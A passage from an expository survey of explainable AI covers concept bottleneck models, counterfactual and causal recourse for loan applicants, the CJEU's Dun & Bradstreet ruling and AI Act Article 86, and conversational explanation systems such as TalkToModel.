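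Havasi and colleagues built a side channel of 100 unnamed yes-or-no concepts for the bird model. It recovered the accuracy lost to an incomplete list, and corrections still worked about as well as in a model with the full list, except when the list was very short. They also proposed a way to estimate how much the side channel matters:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here I(y; c) is how much information the named concepts give about the label, and I(y; c, x) is how much the concepts and the image give together. If C is 1, the side channel adds no information about the label. If C is 0.6, the named concepts account for only 60% of the available information, so the explanation is partial. The user can also run the model without the side channel and accept the lower accuracy.

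Another drawback is that, in principle, someone must label the concepts in every training image. Later methods avoid this by fitting a bottleneck to an already trained network. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) describes one such method, in which a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, a network that measures how well a phrase matches a picture, scores them for each image. The method then trains a concept layer to reproduce these scores and a simple linear formula to predict the label from them, without retraining the original network.

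The formula replaces the last part of the old network, so it explains the decisions of a new model rather than those of the old one. The new model's concepts are only as reliable as CLIP, which may match a phrase to a picture that does not show what the phrase describes. The scores are also soft, so they can leak information beyond the concepts they name. Models of this kind still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026).

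### Is leakage always bad?

Espinosa Zarlenga's main argument is that some leakage is necessary, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. He tested this with 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified the correct species in 47.6% of photographs, while a model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values reached 73.3%.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The model must keep the information about the label that the concepts miss, and what it knows about each concept must stay in the part that a correction changes. To encourage both, he adds a third loss, which is the label loss after the program has replaced every concept score with its true value:

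L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Several leaky models hardly responded to corrections unless they were trained with this loss, which made them improve when the program corrected them. With this loss, the model with 500 unnamed values was also more accurate than the strict bottleneck at every stage.

For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starting points. He concludes that it is unclear in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable.

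One answer is that 500 small weights can add up. The gain of 26 points must come from information outside the 22 concepts, and the user cannot see what that information is. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a strict bottleneck cannot fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. This seems to confuse identifying the species with explaining the prediction. The strict model's 22 concepts are not enough to identify every species, but its final step uses nothing else, so they fully explain how it reached its answer, even when the answer is wrong. Whether a full explanation is worth giving up 26 points depends on the use. A birdwatcher would probably prefer the more accurate model, while a patient disputing a diagnosis may need the whole reason.

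*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts extra information about the label if the designer controls it, but rejects any leakage from one concept into another.

Leakage scores can also mislead, because a model that bypasses its concepts can score low. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark, reports how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, scored 0.098. This is consistent with a warning in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that such lists leave more room for leakage. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002, because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

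Park's own model, published on 30 November 2026, keeps hard concepts and is designed so that correcting one concept can also change others. Most earlier models leave the other concepts unchanged, although a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too. Park's network learns its own groups of images, such as birds that are black all over, and predicts the concepts within each group.

Suppose a bird is equally likely to belong to either of two groups. In the all-black group, 90% of birds have a black crown and 90% have a black throat. In the mixed group, 10% have each. The chance that the bird has a black throat is then 50%. If a user confirms that the crown is black, the chance that the bird belongs to the all-black group rises to 90%, and the chance of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

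| Model | Right species, no corrections | After five corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Standard hard bottleneck | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| Best earlier model with linked concepts | 69.9% | 87.5% |
| Park's model | 72.4% | 96.9% |

The corrections again come from the dataset, which assigns the same concepts to every bird of a species, so 96.9% is more than a real user could expect. Park used a smaller image network than Koh and colleagues, which probably explains why the uncorrected figures are lower than theirs. The comparison includes no ordinary network, so it shows progress among bottleneck models but not how much accuracy they still lose relative to an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, Park's model was right only 40% of the time, about the same as a standard soft bottleneck.

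### Correcting the model's reasons

A corrected concept repairs one prediction. If the next X-ray has the same flaw, the doctor has to correct it again, because the model has learned nothing. In explanatory interactive learning, the user corrects the model's reasons and the program retrains it. Teso and Kersting introduced the approach in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), with a method called CAIPI:

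1. The program picks an unlabelled example that the model is unsure about.
2. It shows the user the model's prediction, with a LIME explanation of which parts of the example mattered.
3. The user corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the reasons are wrong, the user marks the parts that should not have mattered.
4. The program makes copies of the example in which those parts vary but the label stays the same, and adds them to the training data.
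5. It retrains the model and starts again.

For example, if a model recognises wolves by the snow behind them, the user marks the snow, and the copies of the image show the wolves on other backgrounds. This method needs no list of concepts and works with any model that can be retrained.

Teso and Kersting tested whether such explanations help people judge a model that is still learning. Participants watched a program learn to classify small images by a rule about their top two corners. Without explanations, 35% believed it had learned the right rule. When the explanations came to highlight the two corners, 65% did. When the classifications were correct but the explanations highlighted the wrong pixels, only 12% did. The explanations moved people's trust in the right direction, though about a third of those who saw the correct ones remained unconvinced.

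Teso and Kersting used only simulated users to test whether corrections improve a model. These users always gave the right label and marked every wrong reason. Real users will miss some wrong reasons, and they can only mark parts of an example, whereas a chat-based system would let them object in words. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys the many methods that followed, some for training new models and others for repairing existing ones.

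Weld and Bansal foresaw that corrections of this kind would be difficult because the user responds to a simplified explanation, and the program must translate that response into a change in a model that works differently. CAIPI does this by adding new training examples, which do not depend on the model's inner workings. But if LIME has misdescribed the model, the user may spend time on a fault that does not exist and miss the real one.

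## A refused loan: causal advice and what European law requires

The people who run a model can correct its concept scores or retrain it, but the people affected by its decisions usually can't. Someone who is refused a loan may want to know what would have had to be different for the bank to approve it, either to dispute the refusal or to do better next time.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people a counterfactual explanation of every automated decision about them. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused him because he earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered the loan if he had earned £45,000. All his other details stay the same in the comparison. The explanation describes the nearest change that reverses the decision, which a program finds by choosing the input x that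 minimises

dist(x, x₀), subject to h(x) ≠ h(x₀)

Here x₀ is the applicant's actual data, h is the model's decision and dist measures how different two sets of data are. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether a year in a job counts for more than £1,000 of savings, and such choices affect which change is nearest. The applicant may also be unable to make the nearest change. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

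The lender can do all this without revealing its formula. Wachter and colleagues hoped that such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better one. For the first two purposes, the explanation only has to be true of the model. They compare it to explaining a person's belief. If someone trusts an acquaintance only because he is a Capricorn, his star sign correctly explains the trust, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Advice on what to change also has to be true of the world, because the applicant has to act there, and changing one thing often changes others.

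### When the nearest change is bad advice

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show the problem with a bank that approves a loan if

income + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income to five times her savings and requires a total of $225,000. An applicant with an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000, so she is refused. If only one amount changed, she would need an income of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people in her position save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to her savings. Together, these would increase her total by $25,000, which is enough for the loan.

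| Change | Income | Savings | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 | Refused |
| Income rises by $25,000, savings stay the same | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 | Approved |
| Income rises by $10,000, savings stay the same | $85,000 | $25,000 | $210,000 | Refused |
| Income rises by $10,000, savings follow | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 | Approved |
| Income rises by $25,000, savings follow | $100,000 | $32,500 | $262,500 | Approved |

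The statement that she needed an income of $100,000 correctly describes the bank's rule. But if she followed it as advice, she would seek a raise two and a half times as large as the one she needs.

Such advice can also fail completely. Karimi and colleagues imagine rice growers who learn that their field would yield more at a higher altitude. But the temperature drops by about one degree for every 100 metres climbed, which may cancel the benefit. Something similar could happen to the loan applicant. Suppose the bank also adds $3,000 to the total for each year in the current job and raises its threshold to match, and she has been in her job for ten years. If she gets her $10,000 raise by changing employers, her total rises by $25,000 because of the raise but falls by $30,000 because she loses those ten years, so she ends up further from approval.

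Karimi and colleagues prove that an applicant who acts on a nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to reach the situation it describes only if the inputs she changes do not affect her other inputs. That is rarely true of the facts on a loan application.

### Calculating the effects of an action

To give better advice, a program needs a structural causal model, a set of equations that show how each variable depends on its causes. For the two inputs in the example, the equations are

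income = U₁

savings = 0.3 × income + U₂

The background variables U₁ and U₂ stand for everything the equations leave unexplained, such as an inheritance or an unusually low rent. A full structural causal model also specifies how these variables vary across the population. Each equation works in only one direction. A raise increases the applicant's savings, but a gift that increases her savings does not give her a raise. A correlation between income and savings does not show which causes the other.

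The program works out the effect of a raise to $85,000 in three steps:

1. **Abduction:** it infers the background variables from what it knows about her. U₂ is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000, or $2,500.
2. **Action:** it replaces the equation for income with "income = 85,000" and leaves the equation for savings alone.
3. **Prediction:** it recalculates everything that depends on income. Her savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500, or $28,000, and the bank approves the loan.

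Abduction makes the answer specific to her. If U₂ is zero on average, a typical person with an income of $85,000 has only $25,500 in savings, and the bank would refuse that person.

Karimi and colleagues then search for the easiest action that changes the decision, whereas an ordinary counterfactual method searches for the nearest input that does. The user can rule out impossible actions. For example, an applicant can't change her birthplace, and she can't set her own credit score, though it may change as a result of other things she does. The user also specifies whether an action replaces an equation or adds to it. If the applicant borrows $5,000 from her family, she will presumably go on saving part of her income, so the program should keep the equation for her savings and add the $5,000 to it.

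Karimi and colleagues tried this on German credit data. One 32-year-old man had applied for a 24-month loan of $1,938, and the model classed him as a risk. The advice from the nearest counterfactual was, in effect, to wait six years. The causal advice was to apply a year later for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. This took 42% less effort by the researchers' measure. Across 50 people, following the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than following the causal advice when the bank's model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

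The direction of this result was guaranteed, because the causal method considers every permitted action, including those the counterfactual suggests, and picks the one that works with the least effort. Only the size of the reduction in effort is informative, and it depends on the equations. Karimi and colleagues assumed which variables affect which and fitted linear equations to the data. They used the same equations to find the advice and to predict that it would succeed, and nobody tried the advice in practice.

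Advice based on wrong equations can be worse than none. If the loan applicant actually saves only 10% of any extra income, a raise to $85,000 brings her savings to $26,000 and her total to $215,000, and the bank refuses her again. The ordinary counterfactual, a raise to $100,000, would still have worked. In this example, the causal advice requires a smaller raise but depends on an assumption about her saving habits. The equations also leave out time, since she won't have the extra $3,000 in savings on the day her salary goes up.

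Karimi and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it relies on the true causal model, which people rarely know. A follow-up, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), takes a probabilistic approach to this problem. But ordinary counterfactual advice also makes a causal assumption, that the inputs do not affect one another or that people can hold them fixed without effort. Karimi and colleagues still think ordinary counterfactuals are useful for checking a model for unfairness and finding errors in a person's data.

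Even correct causal advice may change only the decision, because the equations cover the applicant's income and savings but not whether she will repay.

### Are all explanations causal?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, extends the argument from advice to all of explainable AI. Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation good, and many blame the lack of a correct explanation to compare with. Karimi argues that a correct explanation exists in the causal model of the system being explained, and that researchers have made little effort to find it.

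He sorts the field's methods by which of six questions they are meant to answer. The first two columns of the table follow his classification, and the third lists what someone would need to answer each question.

| Question | What it is about | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| What explains the distribution of the data? | The world | Knowledge of causes in the world |
| What underlying factors generate the data? | The world | Knowledge of causes in the world |
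| How does the model turn inputs into outputs? | The model | Access to the model |
| How do the model's internal mechanisms work? | The model | Access to the model's internals |
| Why did the model make this decision? | One decision | Access to the model |
| Why would the decision differ if the input had been different? | One decision | Access to the model, and for advice also knowledge of causes in the world |

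Karimi presents two theorems about these six questions. According to the sufficiency theorem, someone who has the true structural causal model can answer all six accurately and completely, assuming that no variable causes itself through a loop and no unmeasured factor influences several variables at once. According to the necessity theorem, any model that differs from the true one in an equation or in the distribution of the background variables gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six.

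Both theorems follow almost directly from how Karimi sets up the problem. He defines an accurate and complete answer as one that exactly matches what the true causal model predicts, so we should expect the true causal model to provide such answers.

The necessity theorem depends on an assumption that the six questions separate all the models under consideration. This means that for any two different models, at least one question gets different answers. Let M be the true model and N any other. By the assumption, there is a question Q for which

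Q(N) ≠ Q(M)

The accurate answer is Q(M) by definition, so N's answer to this question is wrong. This completes the proof, which does little more than apply the assumption to M and N.

Is the assumption true? Karimi defends it for models that fit the same data but disagree about which of two variables causes the other. An intervention would tell these apart, since raising income changes savings in only one of them. But some models differ in ways that no action could reveal. In the loan example, one could measure U₂ in thousands of dollars and write

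savings = 0.3 × income + 1,000 × U₂

The equation and the distribution of U₂ have both changed, but every prediction about income, savings and the loan is the same. Under the necessity theorem, this harmless variant would count as wrong unless the separation assumption excludes it. This is a technicality, but it shows that the theorem needs the assumption and that the assumption doesn't hold automatically.

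A larger gap is that the necessity theorem concerns the six questions together. A person usually wants an answer to just one, and the theorem does not show that she needs the true causal model of the world to get it. For example, anyone who can run the bank's rule can find out that it refuses an applicant with an income of $85,000 and savings of $25,000, without knowing how income affects savings.

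In an appendix, Karimi argues that answering each question requires the true causal model. He warns, when discussing how a model turns inputs into outputs, that a hidden factor might influence both and make them look connected. This is a danger for someone who has only records of a model's past behaviour, as ProPublica had for COMPAS, but not for someone who can run the model and choose its inputs.

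Karimi recognises elsewhere that the world and the model each have their own causal structure. A neural network's equations are its layers and weights, which its makers know exactly. By the sufficiency theorem, they can already answer every question about how the network works. They still call it a black box because nobody can follow billions of small steps. Karimi accepts this and wants researchers to group the steps into a few variables that people understand. The makers would then have an intelligible causal model as well as the correct one they already have. To find it, researchers still have to run causal tests, changing values inside the network to check that the simpler variables behave as the network does.

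Karimi criticizes LIME for changing inputs independently, which produces unrealistic cases. By the same distinction, this is a fault when advising an applicant, but not when testing whether a model uses race.

### Karimi's replies

Karimi anticipates the objection that his theorems are circular. He describes the true causal model as a "normative ideal" and compares it to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best predictor the data allow. Nobody has that classifier either, but it defines the target for other predictors. He admits that he is replacing one hard problem with another. Learning causes from data is difficult when important factors are unmeasured, and several causal structures often fit the same data equally well. He would still rather researchers work on a well-defined hard problem than produce more explanation methods that nobody knows how to judge.

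The comparison with classifiers only partly works. Researchers can measure a classifier's accuracy on new cases without knowing the best possible classifier. But they cannot tell from old loan records how close a causal model is to the truth, because a wrong model may predict those records perfectly. They need experiments or outside knowledge. The ideal is useful for judging claims about AI models because experiments on them are easy to run, unlike experiments on people's incomes.

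For explanations of the world, Karimi recommends working with partial causal knowledge. A bank may not know all the causes of repayment, but it can build in the relationships it does know and test how much its advice changes if they are slightly wrong. He expects causal explanations to hold up better when circumstances change, because a change usually affects only one causal mechanism. He also grants that explanations based on correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. The people who discovered the asthma problem, for example, had no causal model of pneumonia.

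So Karimi's considered view is that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what its recipient wants to do. This claim is much weaker than the necessity theorem suggests, and easier to defend. An applicant who disputes a refusal needs to know what the model did, while one who plans to reapply needs to know how her own actions would change her application.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

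The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, has since found that it does, in its judgment of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

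An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet objected that the logic was a trade secret and that it had already told CK enough. It had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally.

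In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for CK to understand her score. The company gave her nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to act. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which noticed that the company's information seemed to be false. According to the score CK had received, her credit was very good, yet for the phone contract she had been assessed as unable to pay €10 a month.

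The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the company should disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data got the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether it had told her the truth. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

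The CJEU held that CK has a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated decision worked and of its result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form that is concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the data were used.

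The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't use the complexity of its calculation as an excuse. The CJEU derived this from the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people give their views on an automated decision and contest it, and they can't contest it effectively unless they understand the reasons for it.

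The CJEU also suggested that it might be enough for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, much as Wachter and colleagues had proposed. The CJEU presented it as one possibility and left the Vienna court to decide whether it was sufficient.

Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law normally denied people access whenever it would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

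All this applies when a company makes a purely automated decision that seriously affects someone. Dun & Bradstreet only supplied a score, and the phone company made the decision. But as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the CJEU had ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract.

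### The judgment and the four demands

The CJEU did not set out to define a good explanation in general, but its ruling bears on all four demands.

An explanation has to reflect the calculation that the company "actually applied". Equal weighting of CK's data apparently did not produce the result that the phone company used, so the CJEU required an explanation of the difference. This seems to rule out explaining a decision with a substitute model that reaches its results in another way, the practice Rudin objects to. A company can still explain a decision post hoc, since it can get a faithful counterfactual by running its own model.

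However, CK may find it hard to check whether the explanation is true. An independent analyst could have tested it using the formula and the list of other scores. A short counterfactual is easier to understand but gives the analyst little information to test it with. The CJEU pointed out that she has a separate right to verify that her personal data are correct, but it did not adopt the expert's list. If the company claims secrecy, a court or authority will see material that may be withheld from her.

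The GDPR only partly meets the demand for follow-up questions and corrections. It lets CK have wrong data corrected, give her views, ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision, but it does not clearly let her put her own questions to the model. Many counterfactuals are true of any decision, so the company has some freedom to choose a convenient one. It could tell her what would have happened with a higher income when she wants to know what would have happened without a debt that isn't hers.

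The CJEU took the demand for intelligibility most seriously. Its rejection of bare formulas is also an answer to Karimi's sufficiency theorem, because a complete and accurate account of a decision may still fail to explain it to the person concerned. The CJEU did not say how to find out whether a person has understood. A judge will probably read the explanation and decide whether it is intelligible, but in experiments, users often misread explanations they believe they have understood.

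A counterfactual of the kind the CJEU described only has to be true of the company's calculation. The bank in the loan example could tell its applicant that she would have needed an income of $100,000, even though a raise to $85,000 would have been enough in practice. This makes sense because the CJEU was mainly concerned with contesting decisions. The judgment does not require companies to advise people on how to succeed next time, or to show that the factors in a score really cause people to default.

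The ruling need not make credit models less accurate. The CJEU did not require companies to use interpretable models, and a company can find counterfactuals for any model it can run. A company that cannot explain its black box intelligibly would have to look for a model it can explain. On the credit data from the FICO contest, switching to such a model would have hardly reduced accuracy.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

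The EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, contains another right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, a person has this right if an organisation bases a decision about her on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

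Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the courts as examples of the areas Annex III covers.

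Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 also covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system, such as when a loan officer considers the system's score together with an interview and then decides for herself. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. Article 86 may also require less detail about the model. A bank might argue that saying a low score was the main reason for a refusal is enough to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if the bank does not explain how the score was produced. The CJEU's judgment interprets the GDPR, so it does not settle whether that is enough under Article 86.

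It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main rules on Annex III systems, which are in three sections of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so on a literal reading Article 86 has applied since August 2026.

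But Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no credit-scoring system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the "rules for high-risk AI systems in Annex III" and does not mention Article 86 separately.

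The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that keeps its present scoring system unchanged might therefore never have to give applicants an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR would still require one for automated refusals.

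## Explanation as conversation: a formal proposal and its tests with users

European law entitles the customer in the Austrian credit case to an explanation, but it gives her no clear way to put her own questions to the model. *The Explanation Game* (Watson and Floridi, 2020) sets out mathematically how a person could question a model and how to score what she learns. The proposal includes all four demands: the explanation has to match the model, the user learns by asking questions, each question is about what would happen if something changed, and an explanation counts as simple only if the particular user can follow it.

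The game has two players, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to know why a model made one particular prediction, such as the refusal of her loan. Bob is on her side and can run the model as often as he likes. He tries to teach her to predict what the model would do in cases like hers. Giving her the complete formula of a large neural network would not enable her to do so.

### How a round works

Alice starts by telling Bob four things:

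- which prediction puzzles her, and what outcome she expected or wanted instead
- what terms she thinks in, for example the strokes of a handwritten digit instead of its pixels
- which actions she is choosing between, such as suing the bank or not
- which causes she suspects, how likely she thinks each one is, and how well each action would turn out under each cause

Bob brings a family of simple models, such as short rule lists, and a measure of error, which can give more weight to cases close to Alice's. The round then goes as follows:

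1. Bob translates the model's inputs into Alice's terms. If she asks about something that is not an input, such as race, he trains another model to estimate it from the inputs, such as her postcode.
2. He runs the original model, f, on many cases and fits a simple model, g, to the results.
3. Alice asks what g predicts when she changes one thing. Bob gives her the answer and tells her how large g's error is.
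4. After many such questions, Alice has formed her own picture, h, of how g behaves.
5. She revises her beliefs about the causes and works out her best action.

Bob can offer several translations and several simple models in the same round. Each resulting explanation gets three scores:

accuracy: the error of g, compared with f

simplicity: the error of h, compared with g

relevance: the largest value of Σ P(c | E) × u(a, c) among Alice's possible actions a

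In the last line, c is a possible cause, P(c | E) is how likely Alice thinks it is after the round, and u(a, c) is how well action a turns out if c is the true cause. The first two scores are errors, so lower is better, while higher is better for relevance. The simplicity score lets Bob measure intelligibility. If Alice predicts g correctly, g is simple for her, even if it looks complicated to someone else.

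Often no explanation is best on all three scores. One explanation dominates another if it is better on at least one score and no worse on the rest. Suppose a list of ten rules matches the model in 95% of cases, but Alice predicts the list's output correctly only 70% of the time. A list of three rules matches the model in 85% of cases, and she predicts its output correctly 95% of the time. If the lists are equally relevant, neither dominates the other. The explanations that no other explanation dominates form the Pareto frontier, and Alice chooses among them according to what she needs.

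### The bank's convenient explanation

Watson and Floridi work through a round in which a bank lends to anyone who is white or wealthy. Alice, who is black and poor, asks why it refused her. The table compares the bank's decisions with two possible explanations, that it decides by wealth and that it decides by race.

| Applicant | Bank's decision | Predicted from wealth | Predicted from race |
|---|---|---|---|
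| White and rich | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| White and poor | Approve | Refuse (wrong) | Approve |
| Black and rich | Approve | Approve | Refuse (wrong) |
| Black and poor (Alice) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, each explanation has an error of 0.25. Alice can follow both perfectly, so they are also equally simple.

The two explanations would lead her to act differently. Suing gains her 5 if race was the cause and loses her 1 if wealth was, and not suing is worth 0. At first she thinks the two causes are equally likely. If the bank tells her about wealth, she becomes 90% sure that wealth was the cause. Suing is then worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4, so she does nothing, and the explanation has a relevance of 0. If Bob tells her about race, she becomes 90% sure that race was the cause, and suing is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4. The explanation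 from race therefore dominates the one from wealth.

Watson and Floridi call this problem counterfactual eclipse. The bank's explanation is accurate and simple, but it hides the fact that matters to Alice. On these numbers, it is worse than no explanation. Without it, she would have gone to court, because the expected value of suing was 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.

The example works only because Bob is allowed to mention just one factor. The whole rule, "white or wealthy", has no error and is almost as easy to follow, and from it Alice would learn that race counted. But a real model may have hundreds of inputs, and somebody has to decide which to mention.

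Relevance would be a dangerous score on its own because it rises whenever Alice comes to expect a better outcome, even if she is wrong to. If the bank had looked only at wealth, a false claim about race would still make suing look worth 4.4 to Alice if she believed it. In the game, Bob would report that this explanation is wrong for half of the applicants, and a rational Alice would discount it. In practice, the person in Bob's role might work for the bank and have a reason not to report the error.

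### What the game assumes about its players

Watson and Floridi give three conditions under which a round is almost certain to reach the Pareto frontier as Bob collects more data:

- Bob's and Alice's families of models are not so flexible that they could fit any data at all. The technical requirement is a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that a family can sort in every possible way. It ensures that errors measured on a sample approach the true errors.
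- Every question about a change has a single answer that the data and the model can settle.
- Alice is rational and revises her beliefs consistently.

The second condition is easy to meet if Alice asks only about the model's own inputs. Nothing else affects the model's output, the same inputs always give the same output, and it takes little compute to run again. If she asks about race but the model uses postcodes, Bob has to work out how the two are related in the world, and he faces all the difficulties that Karimi's loan applicant faced.

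The result is also limited because an explanation on the frontier is only the best available from that starting point, and every explanation there may still be too inaccurate or too difficult for Alice. The round is fast only if Bob can choose his translation quickly. A model with p inputs has 2^p possible selections of inputs, so he can't try them all and has to choose by judging what Alice cares about.

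One objection is that hardly anyone could play Alice's part, because she has to assign probabilities to causes and numbers to outcomes, and then reason without mistakes. Watson and Floridi reply that idealisations are useful in science, as frictionless planes are in physics, and that Alice can start with vague answers and refine them from round to round. They add that "Alice" may be a team with statistical software. This reply is convincing for a regulator, but a refused applicant is in a weaker position. She may not know which causes to suspect, and a cause missing from her list gets no probability however many questions she asks.

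No existing method implemented the game when they proposed it. They complain that LIME and SHAP do not let the user specify the outcome she expected. SHAP's comparison with the average prediction is of little use to someone with an average credit score who wants to know why her score isn't higher.

### What doctors and policy researchers asked for

To find out whether people would want to question a model in this way, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, held half-hour interviews with 26 people who used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and twelve were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loans. Eleven said they understood how LIME works, and none understood the details of any other method.

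The interviewers first asked an open question about what else explanations should offer. Twenty-four people brought up some kind of dialogue, and one more wanted it when asked about it. One interviewee called it "extremely frustrating" to get a single explanation and be unable to follow it up. Many imagined questioning a model as they would question a colleague about a diagnosis.

Their more specific wishes were these:

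| What the conversation should do | People who agreed (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Spare them from learning and writing commands | 24 |
| Say how accurate each explanation is | 24 |
| Remember the context and allow follow-up questions | 23 |
| Answer in real time | 21 |
| Choose the explanation method for them | 17 |

The wish for accuracy is the most interesting because a more pleasant interface would not satisfy it. One person said they constantly worried about relying on an incorrect explanation. In Watson and Floridi's game, Bob reports the explanation's error with every answer, but ordinary tools often omit it.

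Everyone interviewed already used explanations at work, so the interviews are weak evidence about loan applicants or patients. The interviewees also described what they expected to help them, and most had not yet tried it.

### Turning a question into an operation

Three of the researchers from the interview study also helped build a system of the kind their interviewees wanted. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that answers typed questions about any model that classifies rows of a table. A language model translates each question into a small programming language, another part of the program runs the result, and the answer appears as text.

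For example, a user of a diabetes model might ask what it predicts for patients over 30, and what would happen if their body mass index (BMI) went up by 10. The program breaks this into operations:

| Part of the question | Operation |
|---|---|
| Patients over 30 | *filter*: keep only the rows with an age above 30 |
| What the model predicts | *predict*: run the model on those rows |
| If BMI went up by 10 | *change*: add 10 to BMI in each row, then predict again |

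The model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of these patients before the change and 69.9% after it. If the user then asks how important BMI is "for this group", the program looks up the last filter and applies it again. BMI is, on average, about the third most important of the eight inputs. Other operations find counterfactuals or describe the kinds of patients for whom the model is often wrong. When several methods could answer a question, the program runs them all, measures how closely each one matches the model and uses the one that matches best.

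The percentages come from running the diabetes model, so they are faithful to it. But they would be a poor basis for advising a patient, because the *change* operation raises BMI and leaves blood sugar the same.

The translation from question to command is the weak point. Slack and colleagues restrict the language model's output to valid commands, but a valid command can still be the wrong one. They tested the translations on questions that crowd workers had reworded. Their best language model produced exactly the intended command for 77% of questions about diabetes, 66% about COMPAS and 64% about German credit data. For commands with a structure that had not appeared in its training, the figures were 51%, 24% and 45%. When the translation is wrong, the user may get a true answer to a question she did not ask, which is harder to notice than an error message.

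Newer language models need no special training for this job, but they still make such mistakes. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (October 2026), Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla tested six of them on 343 requests about a heart disease model. The best handled 90% of the requests correctly and the worst 72%. When a user forgot to say which patient she meant, two of the models sometimes picked patient 0 or patient 1 without telling her.

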